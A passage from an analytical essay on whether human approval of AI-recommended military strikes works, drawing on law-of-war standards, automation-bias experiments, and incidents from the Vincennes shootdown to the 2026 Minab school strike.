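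In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a similar test to Stanislav Galić, whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. The judges considered whether a "reasonably well-informed person" in his circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test gives much less protection to an officer who approved a target without asking how old the image was than to one who made an honest mistake.

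AI tools change what information is available to commanders. Ezekannagha reads the Law of War Manual as requiring commanders who use these tools to learn how they work, since otherwise they can't assess the information in good faith. Ezekannagha also asks whether an officer who ignores a tool built to reduce uncertainty might breach the same duty. The question is unresolved, but refusing to use AI may not always be the safe legal choice.

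Relying on AI can be reasonable. Commanders already rely on radar and on analysts whose reasoning they can't fully reconstruct. If tests show that a model misidentifies tanks less often than people do, using it may be one of the precautions the law requires. But a commander can ask an analyst why a building is on a target list and judge the answer, whereas Trabucco and Larsen note that with many AI systems nobody can trace how the system reached a recommendation or confirm that it worked as intended. They add that such a system frames the military problem as well as the possible solutions, so it can influence what a commander thinks is necessary.

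Testers can measure how often an image model labels a bus as a truck, but it is much harder to put an error rate on a language model's explanation of why a building matters. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) cites reports that US forces have used language models, including Claude and Grok, in operations. It also cites repeated warnings from technical experts that such systems are unsuitable for decisions that could cause irreversible harm. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) raises the concern that states will come to accept probabilities in place of legal assessments.

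Suppose a model identifies targets correctly 94 percent of the time, and an officer approves 200 strikes based on its identifications. About 12 of those strikes will hit the wrong target. Each approval may look reasonable by itself, since a human analyst might do no better. But the officer knows to expect these mistakes, and it would be unreasonable not to look for them.

Reliance is therefore easiest to defend when testers have tried the model in similar conditions, the officer uses it only for the question they tested, and someone checks the answer against evidence the model did not produce. It stops being defensible once there are good reasons to doubt the model. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that a commander must then stop using the system, even if ordered to use it. That is a lot to ask of a major in wartime, so the officials who issue such an order should also give the major a way to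 suspend the order.

### Answering for subordinates

An officer who approves an unlawful strike can be personally guilty of a crime. Under the separate doctrine of command responsibility, a court can also convict a commander for the crimes of subordinates if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent, report or punish them. Miller, in *Command Responsibility*, a 2021 article on autonomous weapons, explains that commanders also have to seek out information that is reasonably available. They can't defend themselves by citing assurances that they should have known were unreliable. The doctrine applies at every level, including to the civilians who run the military.

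The doctrine of command responsibility fits AI recommendations imperfectly because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. An operator who honestly and reasonably believed a wrong label may not have committed a crime either, in which case the commander would not be liable under it.

Miller relies instead on commanders' duties to train their forces and investigate incidents. If a lower commander misused a weapon because headquarters had overstated its reliability, the higher commander may face discipline for poor training. The lower commander may also be liable if he or she should have noticed the problem.

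Some scholars see a loophole, because a commander who takes every reasonable step is not liable when the AI does something nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that a failure can be unforeseeable only once. A satellite-guided bomb can also go astray without anyone breaking the law, but its user then has to find out why and prevent a repeat. If investigators cannot find out why an AI failed, commanders may have to sharply restrict its use or stop using it.

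That reply is weaker for software that changes often, because a new version may make a new kind of mistake, and its users can again say it was the first of its kind. A commander should therefore treat errors after an update as foreseeable, even if nobody can predict the particular error, and require new tests before relying on the new version.

### When the approver takes the blame

The officer at the approval gate may be blamed for other people's faults. A company builds the model, an agency maintains the database, and officials decide how many targets each officer has to review, but the person who clicks "approve" is the easiest to identify after a bad strike. A legal requirement for approval could make this worse because an officer would have to sign for each strike.

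According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, the military's internal report on the strike denied that the technology caused the mistake and called it a "common – but sometimes devastating – human error in wartime". The post argues that human error may not be so easy to separate from AI systems that influence how people process intelligence. Nobody has publicly established what part AI played. But the phrase "human error" does not identify who erred. It could have been the person who approved the strike or an analyst who left a record unchanged for a decade.

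The best reply is that if a recommendation could excuse an approval, commanders would have a reason to let software recommend everything. Trabucco and Larsen conclude that an Israeli commander could not escape blame by pointing to Gospel, because people at several levels authorize each target and remain responsible for checking it. Under Miller's argument, higher-level commanders are also responsible if they provided bad training or ignored earlier incidents.

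This reply works within the armed forces, but command responsibility generally does not extend to a software company or the designer of a confusing screen. Investigators can still divide the blame fairly if they know what the approver saw. The officer should have stopped if the screen showed that an image was ten years old, but if it showed no date, most of the fault lies with the people who designed and accepted the screen. Ezekannagha would also make a named person at each level responsible for managing the system and monitoring updates, so that it is clear who is responsible for an outdated database before anything goes wrong.

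### Five procedures for a ninety-second decision

An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has the authority to approve a strike but little time and no set procedure for deciding. At 2:47 a.m., the commander receives a recommendation from an ally's AI model with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target. The commander has 90 seconds, including 30 for the Australian lawyer on the radio. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, puts a question to the allied intelligence staff, and approves the strike. It goes as planned, but the commander improvised the procedure and spends six months wondering whether it was right.

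Australia has principles for military AI but no published standard for this moment. The article says that in practice its commanders follow whichever standard an ally has built into the targeting tool. It proposes five procedures that units could try before the doctrine arrives:

- The operator reads out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any warning about where the data came from. The commander acknowledges each item aloud before approving.
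- Staff flag a recommendation if the training data is of unknown origin, an ally supplied it, or someone has recently updated the model. The flag adds paperwork and can trigger a later review, but does not stop the strike.
- A second officer has to agree if the expected civilian harm passes a threshold, or if the recommendation comes from an ally.
- The lawyer asks five set questions. They cover whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI, whether the strike is proportionate, where the data came from, whether Australian rules allow the strike, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds.
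- After each AI-recommended strike, the unit records the model, its score, the evidence used to verify the target and any flags. Higher headquarters collects the records and uses them to improve doctrine.

The lawyer's questions are the most useful of these because they test authority under the commander's own rules and require evidence from outside the model. Reading items aloud could easily become a routine that people stop paying attention to. The flag alone is too weak a safeguard for a recently updated model, so a flagged recommendation should at least require approval from the second officer, who should know how the model tends to fail.

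The procedures also have to fit the time available. If the lawyer has 30 seconds for five questions, each question and its answer get six seconds, which is not enough to establish where 16 hours of intelligence came from. Staff could ask some of the questions earlier, while the analysts are still building the case, and leave only recent changes for the last 90 seconds. If the lawyer still can't finish, the unit should treat the unanswered questions as a refusal. The article reminds commanders that they can say no, and a written rule would make it easier to refuse at 2:47 in the morning.

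## What experiments show about people reviewing AI recommendations

A commander's authority to reject a strike prevents a mistaken one only if the commander notices the mistake. Researchers test whether people notice by giving volunteers both good and bad advice and counting how often they follow the bad. Following bad advice from a machine is one form of automation bias. Another form, which an approval gate cannot prevent, is failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, by rejecting sound advice because it came from a machine.

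The results differ widely. In some experiments, most people dropped their own answer when a robot randomly disagreed with them. In others, soldiers were warier of software than of human analysts. The difference seems to come partly from how easily people could check the answer themselves, which depends on the task, the time available and the person.

### Earlier experiments

In the 2000s, engineers at MIT tested a decision aid for the Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Giving the software a larger role in choosing the new target did not necessarily improve the operators' performance, and the tests showed a potential for automation bias. In another MIT experiment, people supervised several drones at once, and those whose software acted unless they objected showed signs of automation bias. This is evidence against veto control, but it does not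 prove that requiring approval is safe.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found a much stronger effect. Each participant saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

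When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory changed their identification 58 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 423 people online did so 67 percent of the time. The two groups' first answers were correct 72 and 65 percent of the time, respectively, but accuracy fell to 54 and 41 percent on the trials where the robot disagreed. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

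The task made people rely on memory because they could not look at the marked image again. An officer with ten minutes to study live drone video is in a much better position, but an officer with three seconds may not be. People who gave way to the robot and changed their answer had rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, using a task whose answers people could check. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random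 whether the advice was right. People were more likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI and weaker among those who knew a lot.

### Cadets and trainee officers

For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 student-age people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier trials, the picture alone was enough to identify the aircraft. When the AI's advice was wrong in those trials, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the comparison group.

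A real gate would have let through more wrong identifications than the 8.3 percent counted here, which excludes cadets who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch.

West Point's training may explain the difference, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but their comparison cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, scoring 77 percent correct in practice compared with 52 percent for the public. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and for knowledge of AI, but neither predicted who would follow bad advice. Another difference is that the public took the test in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools.

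Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, in 8.5 percent of trials against 4.6 percent. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was correct. Their interpretation would be right in a unit where certification showed that an adviser was reliable.

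The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure greatly overstates algorithm aversion. Only about half of the trials included correct advice, so if the figure were accurate, people would have rejected correct advice almost every time they received it. The count seems to include people who identified the aircraft correctly, received the same answer from the AI, and kept their answer.

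Australian trainee officers barely responded to AI labels in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a study by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues. The trainees operated a simulated remote gun that protected soldiers on patrol. Each watched 12 video clips of a person pulling out a weapon, a camera or a phone, and decided whether to shoot. Some clips had labels, right or wrong, like those of a computer-vision system, and others had none.

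The 54 trainees in the first round made the right decision 78 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 trainees, who were right 69 percent of the time. Labels made no significant difference in either round. When a figure in uniform held a rifle in the clear footage, the estimated chance of a right decision was 94 percent whether the label was correct or wrong.

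But when the same figure held an oddly shaped camera, the chance of a right decision fell to 32 percent, so about two thirds of the trainees would have shot someone with a camera. Correct labels did not significantly help. The trainees resisted the software's mistakes by ignoring it, even when it could have saved the person on the screen. With so few participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect in either direction.

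Advice can also change judgments that have no correct answer, such as how many civilian deaths are acceptable. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months doing command exercises with either a robot assistant or a human one. They then had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After their assistant recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again.

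The assistants had offered a different priority but no new facts. The human assistant was as persuasive as the robot, so taking AI out of the process would not remove this problem. A staff officer's recommendation could sway a commander weighing proportionality just as easily.

### Military personnel, senior officers and language models

The largest military study suggests that personnel trust AI too little. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a close replica of a real targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), a co-author, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when the strike would cause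 high collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

This is the best evidence against the common assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But it compares sources of advice and doesn't test whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad, which an approval gate requires. A reviewer could reject many of the software's recommendations and still approve the wrong ones.

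More detailed information eliminated the gap between software and human officers. Explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The explanations made people more willing to approve the software's recommendations, which is an improvement if those recommendations are sound.

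Senior American officers are also cautious, at least in what they say. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI systems from 0 to 1. They gave the most precise systems 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. Systems under partial human control scored 0.68 and fully autonomous ones 0.59. Trust fell to 0.47 when the system posed the greatest risk to civilians. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 percent accurate if no human could be held accountable.

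The survey measured attitudes, which can differ from people's decisions. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study in which participants trusted an AI's judgment more than another person's but performed about equally well with either. An officer who reports distrusting AI in a questionnaire might likewise approve its recommendations when busy.

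There is much less evidence on language models as advisers. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at the US Army's staff college, where AI sped up planning and helped novices apply doctrine more deeply. Military Strategy Magazine reports that experiments with Army staff officers found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and keeping track of long exchanges. Newer models may do better. These results concern planning speed and the models' limits. A test of the approval gate would have to count how many of a model's mistakes the officers caught.

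Such a test could well produce worse results than the aircraft experiment. Anyone can compare a label with a picture in a few seconds, but an officer may need hours to check a language model's fluent paragraph on why a building matters to the enemy.

### The effect on a target list

Suppose software nominates 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 90 percent of the wrong nominations and approves 1, while a careless reviewer rejects 30 percent and approves 7. Both also reject 5 percent of the 90 correct nominations, or 4.5 on average, and approve the other 85.5.

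The careful reviewer approves 86.5 targets, of which 1 is wrong (about 1.2 percent), while the careless reviewer approves 92.5, of which 7 are wrong (about 7.6 percent). The table also includes a reviewer who distrusts the software and rejects half of its nominations without being able to tell which are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Correct targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
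|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Careful | 1 | 85.5 | 1.2% |
| Careless | 7 | 85.5 | 7.6% |
| Distrustful | 5 | 45 | 10% |

The distrustful reviewer halves the number of mistaken strikes only by halving all strikes. Each remaining strike is as likely to be a mistake as before, and 45 real targets survive, perhaps including launchers that will fire the next day. If the commander responds by asking the software for twice as many nominations, the number of mistaken strikes returns to 10.

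A high rejection rate is therefore poor evidence of careful review. The distrustful reviewer rejects 50 nominations, the careful one about 13 and the careless one about 7. To tell whether a gate works, a commander needs to know how many wrong nominations and how many correct ones it stops.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it and adjust too little. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reports that performance in a face-matching task fell steeply whenever the AI was wrong. The paper cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they decide independently before seeing the AI's prediction.

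Participants in the robot, aircraft and war-dilemma experiments all gave their own answer before they received advice, and many still changed it when the advice disagreed. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments cannot show how much answering first helped. They do suggest that the procedure for handling a disagreement matters. An officer who disagrees with the software should have to look at the evidence again or refer the target to someone else, because an officer who can simply choose again may defer to a confident recommendation.

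A milder version shows the advice only on request. Kokje and colleagues gave 80 people pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. Its answer appeared with the faces for half of the pairs, and people had to press a key to see it for the other half. They did so for 27 percent of those pairs.

Overall accuracy was about the same whether the AI's answer appeared automatically or only on request. When the AI was wrong, people who had not asked for its answer did better. People followed the advice more readily when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically. If an officer asks for help only with the hardest targets, those may also be the targets on which the officer is least able to tell whether the help is any good.

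### Explanations and confidence scores

Kokje and colleagues summarize very mixed findings on whether people decide better when an AI explains its advice. In some studies explanations improved decisions, in some they had no effect, and in others they led people to follow wrong advice more often, because simply seeing an explanation increased their trust. In three face-matching studies, the AI also showed a score for how similar the two faces were, much as targeting software might show its confidence. The scores did not reduce people's reliance on wrong advice in any of the three studies.

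Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. That is the main idea of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), and there is some support for it in medicine. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* tested people reading chest X-rays with an AI that was wrong in 6 of 24 cases. Explanations they could verify helped them check the image itself. Looking in the right place prevents a mistake only if the reader then reaches the right conclusion.

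A checkable explanation for a target might point to the launch tubes on a truck, which the officer can then look for. A score of 94 percent gives the officer nothing to check. A statement that several sources agree can be checked only if the officer can open those sources.

### Warnings and training

General warnings seem to do little while people are using the AI. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells, and the AI always gave wrong advice about one kind of sample. People working alone misclassified those samples 4 percent of the time. People who received the AI's wrong advice misclassified them 35 percent of the time, or 32 percent if the experimenters had warned them about errors. So people can follow bad advice even on a question they would almost always get right alone.

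The warning had a larger effect after the experimenters took the AI away. People who had not been warned still misclassified 24 percent of those samples, compared with 15 percent for people who had been warned and 6 percent for people who had never used the AI. The users had apparently learned the AI's mistake. A targeting analyst whose software keeps labeling grain dryers as generator trucks might start making that mistake too, even without the software.

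The AI was also useful when it was right. On samples with the opposite mix of cells, people who had its advice made errors 3 to 5 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for people working alone. Telling people to disregard the software would lose this benefit, and it might not work. Kokje and colleagues cite a study in which people used an AI's judgments even after being told to ignore them.

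A warning that AI can make mistakes is much vaguer than training on a particular model's mistakes. The West Point comparison cannot show whether such training works. A better experiment would randomly assign officers to learn a model's known faults, then count how many of its errors they stopped.

### A second reviewer and planted mistakes

Two careless reviewers let through more wrong targets than one careful reviewer. Suppose each careless reviewer stops 30 percent of wrong nominations, they work independently, and either can reject a target. Together they stop 51 percent, so about 5 of the 10 wrong nominations get through. They also reject nearly 10 percent of the correct ones. About 5.7 percent of the approved targets are then wrong, compared with 7.6 percent for one careless reviewer and 1.2 percent for one careful reviewer.

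The real benefit could be even smaller, because the two reviewers may make the same mistake. Face-recognition research gives some support for combining judgments made separately. Kokje and colleagues describe earlier work in which mathematically combining people's ratings with algorithms' ratings gave more accurate results than either alone. In one study, combining one trained examiner with an algorithm produced no errors. However, the examiner made a separate judgment, while an officer at a gate decides whether to approve the algorithm's answer.

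Planting mistakes is a way to measure how good a reviewer is, and experimenters already do it to find volunteers who are not paying attention. Kokje and colleagues put a man's face beside a woman's in each block of trials, had the AI call them a match, and excluded anyone who failed this check at least twice. A headquarters could insert 20 wrong nominations into an officer's work over a month, provided the system could never fire at them. A careful reviewer would stop about 18 of them and a careless one about 6.

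The planted targets should be as hard to spot as real mistakes. An obvious error, such as a hospital labeled as a tank, would test only whether the officer is paying any attention. The headquarters should also count the correct nominations that each officer rejects, or officers could pass the test by rejecting everything.

Planted mistakes might also keep reviewers alert, though the experiments described here did not test that. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a model could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. Planted cases would show reviewers more mistakes without adding any to actual strikes.

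### Volunteers, simulated stakes and chosen error rates

The participants in these experiments were volunteers, and most were not experienced officers. At West Point, 45 percent of invited cadets completed the test, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. People who volunteer may be more interested in AI or more careful than those who don't.

In these experiments, nobody dies if a volunteer gets the answer wrong. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* suggests that people may agree with an AI more readily in an experiment because they have little reason to examine its advice closely. Real stakes could make reviewers more careful. But a real headquarters has tired officers, superiors who want more strikes, and enemies who are shooting back, any of which could make reviewers less careful. The experiments can't show whether the stakes or these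 pressures would have the stronger effect.

Experimenters also choose how often the advice is wrong, and they set the rate high to collect enough mistakes to study. The advice was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiment, a quarter of the time for the X-rays and 7.5 percent of the time for the faces. If a targeting model were wrong once in 100 nominations, an officer who reviewed 20 a day would see one mistake every five days on average. A reviewer who catches most mistakes when half the advice is wrong could easily become less watchful after four days without one.

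## What military operations show about human approval

Investigations of mistaken strikes cover the wartime pressures that the experiments leave out. They can't show how often approval fails, because an investigation usually begins only after someone has died. But the best reconstruct what the equipment recorded, what the crew believed and how long they had to decide.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

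On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried the Aegis air-defense system and was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used.

Aegis tracked the plane correctly, and its recordings show that the plane was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew in the ship's combat center told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them. One operator had picked up a military code, probably from a different aircraft on the ground at the airport, and others then wrongly reported that the plane was descending.

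Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who investigated for the Navy, found that Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the plane might be a threat. The gunboats took up much of the captain's attention during that time. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. He also recommended that the ship's large screens show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

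The crew needed Rogers's approval to fire. Rogers told the admiral in charge of the task force that he intended to engage an F-14, and the admiral agreed, provided that the ship warned the aircraft first. This second approval added little protection because the admiral was relying on information from the Vincennes. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat, but he had no part in the decision.

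### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defense system near the Kuwaiti border misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the system's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its transponder had failed. The crew operating the Patriot then fired, believing they were defending themselves, and killed both airmen.

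The British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* puts the operator's time between detection and impact at less than ten seconds, but the board's figure deserves more weight because the board investigated the incident directly. The board also found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. Training had prepared the crew for generic threats but not for recognizing false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, which limited the crew's view of other air traffic. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

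On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as an Iraqi missile, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more control, better displays and better training.

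False alarms were bound to be a problem in that war because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had misclassified one sortie in 1,000 as a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms and nine real ones. An operator who trusted every alarm would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

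Investigators could identify the rule that misclassified the Tornado. ARI points out that the older systems run on explicit instructions that engineers can trace after an accident. A modern image model learns from data instead, so investigators may not find a faulty rule after a similar mistake.

### The Kabul drone strike, 2021

On August 29, 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American troops at the airport three days earlier, and US forces had intelligence about another possible attack involving a white Corolla. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. Analysts watched people load containers into the car and thought the containers held explosives, but they probably held water. A US strike on the car killed Ahmadi and nine members of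 his family, seven of them children.

The people watching the video misread it, and no public finding attributes the error to software. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found no violation of the law of war and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He also found that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child would have been easy to miss. He recommended, among other changes, giving someone in the strike cell the job of challenging the others' conclusions.

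Eight hours is far more time than most proposals for human control would require, but it did not help because the analysts interpreted everything new as support for what they already believed. The case also shows that people approve terrible strikes without a machine's advice, so a mistaken strike involving AI does not prove that AI made approval worse.

### Lavender and Gospel

Israeli intelligence officers have described approvals that took seconds. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham of +972 Magazine reported what six unnamed officers said about Lavender, a system that rated how likely residents of Gaza were to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. They said it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army had approved wide use of Lavender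 after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding the system about 90 percent accurate.

Reviewing 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes each, it would take more than 770 shifts. If the list was 10 percent wrong, it included about 3,700 people by mistake, and checking that each target was a man would have caught only the women among them. The report does not establish how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

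The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. A database that scores each person could fit both the military's description and the one it denied, so the dispute is partly about wording. How long officers spent on each target is a factual question, but the military has not published the records needed to answer it.

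Gospel is less disputed, because the military has acknowledged using it to produce targets quickly. In 2023 Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said that such a system had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 fighting in Gaza, up from about 50 a year before that. He said Israel attacked half of the new targets. Reviewers may have rejected the other half, or the air force may have run out of time to attack them.

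### Maven and language models in the war with Iran

The US military has confirmed that it used Maven on a large scale against Iran. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee on May 14 that Maven and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". Stanley also said that Maven had more than 50,000 users.

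"Seconds" may not describe the time an officer spent on an approval. Elsewhere in the statement, Stanley says the time needed to synchronize targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". The statement is good evidence of Maven's scale and speed, but it can't establish that human approval worked because it doesn't include an error rate, the number of recommendations that people rejected, or the length of a typical review.

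The role of language models is less clear because accounts differ. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that Claude became part of the Maven system in late 2024. Commanders could use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it could process damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026), however, reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers.

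These accounts may describe the same work. If a model picks out a building and an officer enters it as a target a minute later, one person might say the model suggested the target and another might say the officer created it. How much the officer checked in that minute matters for approval, but none of the accounts describes it.

Little is known about Maven's accuracy in Iran either. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects with about 60 percent accuracy, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have surely changed since. AI also assisted dozens of US attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, and Newswav describes a man named Abdul-Rahman as the first known civilian killed in AI-assisted strikes. His death does not show that software chose the target or got it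 wrong.

Retired commanders have defended the use of AI to select targets. Joseph Votel, who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that AI can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people. David Deptula, who planned the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. That distinction is clear when software fires the weapon, but less clear when an officer approves almost everything the software ranks highest.

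NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* found that leaders of the House Armed Services Committee lacked a clear picture of AI's role in the war. Rob Wittman, a Republican member, was still confident that a human was in the loop.

### How many minutes each target could get

A day has 1,440 minutes, so one approver post staffed around the clock has 7.2 minutes for each nomination at 200 a day and 1.44 minutes at 1,000 a day.

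Most of the reported strike rates fall between those two. On March 11, the twelfth day of the war, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report that the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400. According to the White House, the US total passed 13,000 in the first 38 days. The last column of the table shows how many posts would be needed to give each target half an hour.

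| Period | Targets a day | Minutes per target at one post | Posts needed for 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Less than 1.4 | At least 21 |
| United States, first 12 days | 458 | 3.1 | 10 |
| United States, first 38 days | 342 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Israel, first 12 days | 283 | 5.1 | 6 |

A single approver could not have reviewed these targets properly. But staffing eight approval posts around the clock would take only 24 officers working eight-hour shifts, which a headquarters running a major war can find. Central Command has not disclosed how many people shared the approvals, so the strike rates alone do not prove that it approved targets without proper review.

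Much of the vetting may also have taken place before the war, so that the approver only had to check for changes on the day of the strike. The pace of the campaign fell from more than 1,000 targets on the first day to about 410 a day over the next eleven days and 290 a day after that, which is consistent with planners starting from a long list of prepared targets. Approvers have much less time to vet a mobile launcher first seen that morning.

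These figures count only targets struck, but approvers also spend time on those they reject, which leaves less time for each decision. If officers rejected half of all nominations, they had to review twice as many targets as were struck, and the average time per review falls from 4.2 minutes to 2.1. Targets also arrive unevenly through the day, so a post may be quiet for an hour and then receive thirty requests at once.

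Even two minutes is much longer than the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes. ARI bases that number partly on studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers need at least three seconds to understand what is happening and gain little from more than about seven. Finding out who uses a building can take an officer longer than it takes a driver to notice a truck ahead, because the officer may have to open an old file, request a new image and wait for an answer.

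### The school at Minab

On the morning of the first day, February 28, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 people who died there, including 123 children. Early counts were as high as 175. The school taught boys on the ground floor and girls above them. A teacher who survived said the second missile struck less than a minute after the first.

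Officers at Central Command reportedly created the target coordinates from the outdated Defense Intelligence Agency record, which still showed the school as part of the neighboring base. Airwars collected evidence that the mistake was easy to find. Satellite images showed colored walls as early as 2018 and playground markings in the months before the strike. Reuters found the school's website, which had photographs of pupils, and its entry in a local business listing. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, as the law requires. The argument is persuasive here because planners could have checked the building before the war began.

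Later reports describe two warnings. An intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and written a note, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes. The note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored the alerts for the sake of "expediency".

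Both reports could be correct, since an alert might show that a record was old without showing what had changed. If so, an approval gate that blocked strikes on any building with an expired record would have stopped this one, even if nobody knew the building was a school. An alert that staff can dismiss is a much weaker safeguard, especially on the first day of a war.

No public finding establishes how much time the final approver had. Lack of time at that stage was probably not the main cause, because the military had had years to correct the record. If CNN's sources are right, the damaging haste came earlier, when staff were preparing the target.

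### What is known about AI's part at Minab

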